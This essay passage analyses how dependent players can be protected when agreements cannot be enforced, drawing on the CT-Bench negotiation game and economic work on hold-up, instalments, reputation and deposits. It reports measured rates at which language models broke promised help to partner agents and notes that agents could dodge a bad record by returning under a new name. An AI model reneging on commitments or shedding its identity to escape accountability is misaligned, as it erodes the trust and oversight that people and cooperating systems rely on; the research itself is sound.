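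### What smart contracts supply

A smart contract is a program that holds or transfers digital assets when certain conditions are met, often on a blockchain that no single party controls. It can enforce agreements between agents that have no court to turn to. In the CT-Bench example, P-Red could place two red chips in the program before P-Blue helped. The program would then release a chip whenever P-Blue reached one of the agreed tiles. Depositing the chips in advance would also ensure that P-Red had enough to keep its side of the agreement.

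Such a program can act only on the information it receives. A blockchain records transfers of its own assets, but not whether a caterer delivered edible food or a supplier adapted a machine properly. Someone has to report those facts, and the reporter could be mistaken, bribed or hacked. The program also cannot do the work itself. It can pay for the work or confiscate a deposit, so the size of the deposit matters in the same way as the size of a finishing transfer.

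The program also cannot correct a badly chosen agreement. If the players list the wrong tile, it will pay for the wrong tile. To respond to an unexpected event, the players must have written a suitable rule beforehand or given someone the power to change the terms, and that person might then be able to hold one of them up.

Even if nobody can alter a program, the parties can still make another deal outside it. The strict option in the supplier game fails if the buyer can come back with a lower offer. A smart contract could cancel the option permanently, but it could not prevent the buyer from sending the seller a payment of 1 outside the contract and taking the unit. To prevent that, the program would have to control the unit itself, for example by holding the only key that operates it.

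## What protects the dependent player when no contract can be enforced?

On the example board, P-Blue has to help first, and P-Red still holds the red chips when P-Blue needs them. If nobody can enforce P-Red's promise, the players can either reduce how much depends on it or ensure that P-Red loses something by refusing.

### Swapping chips at once

Under direct trading, the players can swap two red chips for two blue ones before either moves. Each then has every chip it needs and doesn't have to rely on the other to keep a promise, so both can score 70.

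Artificial agents have learned a cautious form of this exchange by trial and error. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents traded food on a grid. Each stood at least one square away from its partner, put some food down, and changed places only if the partner put food down too. They never traded on the same square, although that would have been simpler. The researchers then took over one agent at a time and made it cheat in various ways, but no partner gave up its food for nothing. The researchers were surprised, because an agent lost little by being cheated compared with the reward of about 4.5 units that an exchange brought.

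Comparing the two versions of CT-Bench gives some idea of how much the delay affects language models. Wyse and colleagues found that, without contracts, the average joint reward was 0.81 of the maximum with direct trading and 0.77 under Pay-for-Partner. The table shows how often both players finished, with models ordered by how many promised covers they refused.

| Model | Covers refused, Pay-for-Partner | Both finished, Pay-for-Partner | Both finished, direct trading |
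|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 53% |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 54% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 70% |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 51% |
| Reported mean | 32% | 60% | 65% |

The four models that broke the most promises did better when they could swap chips directly, while the two most reliable models did worse. The improvement makes sense because immediate exchange is most useful to players who cannot trust each other.

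Most of the overall gain came from the Mutually Dependent boards, where joint reward averaged 0.93 with direct trading. Under Pay-for-Partner, both players finished in 61% of games on these boards. Even if one player had scored 80 in each of the remaining games, the average joint reward would have been only 0.83.

The Asymmetric boards probably explain why Haiku 4.5 did worse. Its 53% is roughly what would result if both players finished on nearly all the other boards and on only a few of the Asymmetric ones. Under Pay-for-Partner, P-Blue finished on at least 26 of those 40 boards. P-Red apparently helped much less often when it had to hand over a chip immediately, but Wyse and colleagues don't explain why.

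The difference between 0.81 and 0.77 doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, because the two versions also differ in other ways. A player can spend a chip it has bought on any tile of that colour or keep it for 5 points, but can use a cover only for a move. Direct trading also lets P-Blue exchange several chips for one, which gives a self-sufficient P-Red a reason to sell. The prompts also explain different trading rules.

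Immediate exchange is possible only if both sides can deliver at the same time. The two farmers can't swap their weeks of work immediately, because one field ripens later. The buyer in the supplier game could pay before the seller adapts the unit, but then the seller could keep the money and deliver a plain one.

### Buying the chip early

P-Blue can get better terms for a red chip by trading early. At the start of the example board, P-Red cannot move without blue chips, so it has good reason to accept an equal swap. If P-Blue waits until it is standing in front of its last red tile, P-Red can demand up to 10 chips for one red chip.

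The difference follows from Grossman and Hart's point that an owner decides whatever the contract does not specify. Under Pay-for-Partner, P-Red owns the red chip until P-Blue enters the tile, so P-Red decides whether P-Blue can move. If P-Blue already owns the chip, P-Red cannot block the move.

Transferring ownership can also reverse which player is at risk. If P-Red hands over two red chips at the start in return for a promise of two blue covers, P-Blue can then finish alone with 80 points and refuse both covers, leaving P-Red with 0. On a Mutually Dependent board, the players therefore have to exchange chips simultaneously.

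On an Asymmetric board, a one-way sale is safe. If P-Blue needs a single red chip and trades two blue chips for it, P-Red finishes with 75 points and P-Blue with 65. P-Red never needed the blue chips to finish, so it runs no risk. But P-Red could demand many more than two, and P-Blue would accept almost any terms because it would score 0 without the red chip. Getting the chip early protects P-Blue from a later refusal, but not from a steep demand at the start.

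P-Blue loses little by buying early in CT-Bench, because a red chip it doesn't use is still worth 5 points when it finishes. But a publisher that buys a printing press has to maintain it, and may have less use for it than a specialist printer would. Some things cannot be bought in advance at all. The late farmer can buy a tool early, but not the labour he will need from his neighbour next week.

### Paying in instalments

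Parties that cannot deliver everything at once can deliver a little at a time. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) starts from an extreme form of hold-up, in which a buyer can enjoy the whole benefit of a seller's investment without paying, and no contract is possible. If the seller had to invest everything at once, the buyer would pay nothing, so the seller wouldn't invest.

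In one solution, the seller invests a small amount and waits for the buyer to repay it before investing more. The buyer repays because the seller will otherwise stop investing. After each round, the relationship also has a fixed chance of ending for reasons neither side controls.

In their numerical example, a total investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, and the chance of a breakdown after each round is 10%. The best investment is 1, which produces a net gain of 2 − 1 = 1. The table gives the first five rounds, calculated from their formula.

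| Round | New investment | Total investment | Net gain if the relationship ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

After the first instalment, the buyer can leave with a benefit of 2√0.2025 = 0.90 and pay nothing. If it repays every instalment, its expected net gain is also 0.90, so a larger first instalment would make leaving more profitable. As the total invested grows, the buyer gains less from further investment, so the seller's threat to stop weakens and each instalment has to be smaller than the last.

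In general, if u(k) is the benefit and θ is the chance of a breakdown, the total after round t satisfies

u(k<sub>t</sub>) = H + k<sub>t−1</sub>/(1 − θ),

where H is the highest possible value of u(k) − k/(1 − θ). In the example, H and 1 − θ both happen to be 0.9. The total investment approaches 0.81 if the relationship lasts, and the two sides achieve 90% of the best possible gain on average. As the chance of a breakdown approaches zero, they get arbitrarily close to all of it.

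This is the best equilibrium, but there are others. In one, the seller expects no repayment, the buyer expects no further investment, and neither does anything. The arrangement also requires that the buyer and seller can check and repay each small step at little cost. Pitchford and Snyder note that a known fixed cost per round would make cooperation fail. The remaining gains would eventually be smaller than that cost, so there would be a last worthwhile round. The buyer would have no reason to repay in that round, so the seller would not invest in it, and the same reasoning would then rule out each earlier round.

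Public authorities in the United States use a similar approach for building work, under the name "indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity". They order the work in stages and can stop after any stage if the quality is poor.

Instalments do not always have to shrink. Pitchford and Snyder contrast their result with Neher's 1999 model of venture capital, in which the investor acquires collateral as the project develops, so later instalments can be larger. P-Blue gets no such security from its blue covers, because they strengthen P-Red's position and leave P-Blue with nothing it can recover.

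### Why the last chip is still a problem

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, studied exchange between software agents, which can break a deal and vanish. They split the goods and the payment into pieces and looked for a safe order of exchange, in which each agent always gains more by continuing than by disappearing with what it has received.

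An isolated exchange has no safe sequence of deliveries, according to a result from Sandholm's 1996 doctoral thesis that Despotovic, Aberer and Hauswirth report in *Trust-Aware Cooperation*. The agent that delivers last can gain by withholding the last piece, so some outside loss, such as a damaged reputation, has to make that unattractive. If an agent would lose 5 points this way by vanishing, it can be asked for a last piece that it loses up to 5 points by delivering. Earlier pieces can be larger, because an agent that withholds one also loses the rest of the trade.

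Despotovic and colleagues adapted the method for partners who partly trust each other. Each side estimates how trustworthy the other is and decides how much it is willing to be owed. Their algorithm then looks for a schedule of deliveries and payments that stays within both limits. It works only if the goods are divisible and both sides know what each piece is worth.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Ledger Swaps with Packetized Payments* (2021) applies the idea to trading digital assets. In its short example, Alice sends Bob half of an asset, Bob sends the full payment, and Alice sends the other half. Neither side has more than half of the deal at risk at any point. But Alice has all of Bob's money before she makes the last transfer, so she could keep the second half of the asset.

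The players in CT-Bench can't make the last favour very small, because chips are indivisible and giving one up lowers P-Red's score by 5 points. As the earlier analysis of taking turns showed, splitting the exchange into alternating covers reduces P-Red's possible gain from refusing from 10 points to 5. It doesn't reduce P-Blue's loss, because five-sixths of a route is worth nothing to P-Blue, whereas the buyer in Pitchford and Snyder's model benefits from every bit of investment.

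If the last favour is smaller, a little goodwill could be enough to secure it. Pitchford and Snyder suggest that a seller might hammer in the last nail for free, and that a finite exchange might then succeed. P-Red spends 5 points on the last cover if it values each of P-Blue's points at more than 1/14 of its own. If the last piece took only 1 point, that threshold would fall to 1/70.

The players could also avoid knowing which favour is the last. On the example board, P-Red can see that it has no blue tiles left to cross. If the board were partly hidden, P-Red would know only that it might need another blue cover later, which would give it a reason to keep returning favours.

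### When the players meet again

A player who gains 5 points by refusing today can lose more than that later if the refusal ends cooperation. Suppose P-Red and P-Blue expect to play many more Mutually Dependent games. P-Red scores 70 in each if they cooperate and 0 if they don't, and a single refusal ends cooperation for good.

Let δ be the weight that P-Red gives to the next game compared with the current one. It combines the chance that there will be another game with how much P-Red cares about later points. The game after next has a weight of δ², and so on, so future cooperation is worth

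70δ + 70δ² + 70δ³ + … = 70δ/(1 − δ).

When P-Blue asks for its last cover, P-Red gets 70 + 70δ/(1 − δ) if it pays and 75 if it refuses. It therefore pays if

70δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 1/15.

If P-Red cares about later games as much as this one, about a 7% chance that each game will lead to another is enough. If only one more game could follow, and P-Red expected it to be cooperative, the chance of that game happening would need to be at least 1/14.

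P-Red needs a higher weight δ to keep the promise before the last one. When P-Blue asks for the cover for its fourth move, P-Red can refuse both covers and score 80. It keeps the whole agreement only if 70δ/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which means δ ≥ 1/8. A player with a weight of 0.1 would provide the last cover but refuse the one before it.

P-Blue's threat to withhold its blue covers is credible because, if it expects no more red covers, it will score 0 whether or not it helps P-Red. But the threat works only if the players don't know which game will be the last. If they know they will play exactly ten games, P-Red has no reason to keep its promise in the tenth. If P-Blue expects that, it has no reason to help in the tenth game, whatever happens in the ninth. P-Red then has no reason to keep its promise in the ninth either, and the same reasoning can end cooperation in every earlier game.

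Repetition gives the dependent player little protection against a partner that never needs help. On an Asymmetric board, P-Red can score 70 alone. If it also scores 70 by cooperating, it loses nothing when P-Blue stops cooperating, and no weight on the future will make it keep a promise. If it gives one red cover for two blue ones, it scores 75 in each game. Refusing the red cover after receiving both blue ones would give it 80 once and 70 in every later game. It keeps its promise only if its discount factor δ satisfies 5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 1/2.

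Recent experiments give mixed evidence that language models respond to repetition. In ContractSim, telling the models in a prompt that they would deal with the same partner repeatedly was one of the changes that sharply reduced breaches, although being told about repetition may affect a model differently from experiencing it. In Shi and colleagues' dining game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played ten rounds together and became more honest but no more cooperative. Wyse and colleagues leave repeated games of CT-Bench to future work.

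### When partners change or disappear

Wyse and colleagues note that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation requires. An agent that breaks a promise might return under another name.

Let r be the chance that a refusal stays on P-Red's record in later games. If P-Red gives the next game a weight of 1/2, all future cooperation is worth 70 points, and refusing loses it 70r points on average. P-Red keeps both promises if that expected loss is at least 10 points, so r must be at least 1/7. An imperfect record can be enough if future cooperation is valuable. But if P-Red can always switch to a clean name without penalty, r is 0 and refusing no longer puts future cooperation at risk.

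A group could discourage agents from taking new names by offering newcomers worse terms until they have a record, though this would also hurt honest newcomers. It could also attach the record to the person or company that profits from the agent, so that deleting one agent and starting another would not erase it.

If P-Red never meets the same partner twice, its next partner has to hear about the refusal from someone else. Milgrom, North and Weingast examined how reputation supported trade before strong states could enforce contracts. They found that reputation systems have economies of scale and scope, which means a system works better when it covers many traders and many kinds of trade. Traders still needed formal institutions, partly because news of a merchant's past conduct was expensive to pass on and often wrong.

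Punishing cheaters can be difficult even with cheap digital records. *Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (2016) analyses agents that exchange with changing partners and can punish past cheating by cheating in return. An agent that has cheated may not know whether its next partner intends to punish it. If it expects punishment, it cheats too, but if the partner had planned to cooperate, this counts as a new offence and brings more punishment. Information about an offence can also get lost when the agents that would have passed it on are cheating each other. Such punishments may still work, but they may need complicated rules for telling a justified refusal to cooperate from a new offence.

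### Deposits

A deposit can make refusing to pay costly even if the players never meet again. Before P-Blue helps, P-Red gives some chips to a third party. P-Red gets them back if it pays for P-Blue's moves and loses them if it refuses. P-Red can still refuse, which an enforced tile contract would not allow.

The deposit has to be worth more than 5 points to secure only the last cover, and more than 10 to secure both, because P-Red could refuse both. P-Red needs to deposit three chips, since two would leave it indifferent between covering and refusing. It can spare them because it has nine more red chips than it needs for its own route and the two covers. It also has a reason to offer a deposit, because P-Blue might not help without one, and P-Red would then score 0.

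If the third party keeps a forfeited deposit, P-Blue is still stuck. If the deposit is three red chips and goes to P-Blue, P-Blue can use two to finish and keep the third, scoring 75. P-Red would score 65 after breaking its promise, instead of 70 for keeping it.

This gives P-Blue a reason to claim falsely that P-Red refused, because P-Blue now scores 5 points more if P-Red refuses than if it pays. The third party therefore has to be able to see what happened. P-Blue can't hold the deposit itself either, because with three red chips it could finish without giving P-Red any blue covers.

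A third party may not have to supervise every exchange. Sandholm and Wang's *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* (2002) compared exchanges with no third party, with a trusted one, and with one that steps in only if the exchange fails. Whether a safe exchange is possible depends on the goods, the costs of transferring them, the costs of breaking the agreement and the fees for escrow, where a third party holds the goods or money.

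A player can also pledge the same assets to several partners. *A Theory of an Intermediary with Nonexclusive Contracts* (Leitner, 2007) analyses traders who cannot see each other's contracts, so one of them may do this and then default. An intermediary can help by limiting how many contracts each trader may report to it, even if traders can also make secret ones. A deposit that the third party physically holds is safer than a promise that certain chips are available, because P-Red can't spend chips held this way or pledge them to somebody else.

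A small deposit may no longer deter P-Red if breaking the agreement becomes more profitable. Suppose P-Red unexpectedly finds another use for its red chips that is worth 30 points. It would give up a 15-point deposit to pursue that use, even if P-Blue then lost 70 points. The penalty would have to be 70 points to make P-Red take account of P-Blue's whole loss, but P-Red has only 10 chips to spare, worth 50 points in total.

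Sometimes it is better for a party to withdraw. Sandholm and Lesser, in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, let either party leave an agreement by paying the other a set penalty. They showed that this can produce better deals than full commitment and make some overly risky deals acceptable, even when agents withdraw strategically. But someone still has to collect the penalty, which is easier if the parties deposit it in advance.

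### A second route

P-Blue can also protect itself by keeping another route to the goal, as a newspaper might by paying for a standby press. Suppose a larger board has a detour that takes P-Blue ten moves instead of six but needs no red chips. P-Blue can then score 50 without dealing with P-Red. If it first gives P-Red two blue covers and then has to take the detour because P-Red refuses to give anything in return, it scores 40.

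P-Blue now loses 30 points instead of 70 if P-Red refuses. If the players could trade chips at the bottleneck, P-Blue would give at most 6 chips, instead of 10, for the red ones it still needs, so P-Red would have less power to demand a lot in return. But the detour must still be open when P-Red refuses. If it branches off near the start, P-Blue may have to use chips to go back, or may not have enough left to finish.

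The detour doesn't make P-Red any more willing to keep its promise, because refusing both covers still saves it 10 points. It does change whether P-Blue should help in the first place. Without a detour, P-Blue has nothing to lose, so any chance of getting help in return is worth taking. With one, it gives up a safe 50 points. If q is the chance that P-Red will pay for both moves, P-Blue should help only if

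70q + 40(1 − q) ≥ 50,

which means that q has to be at least 1/3.

If P-Blue trusts P-Red less than this, it takes the detour and gives no blue covers. P-Red then cannot leave the start and scores 0, so it has a much stronger reason to offer a deposit or an immediate swap.
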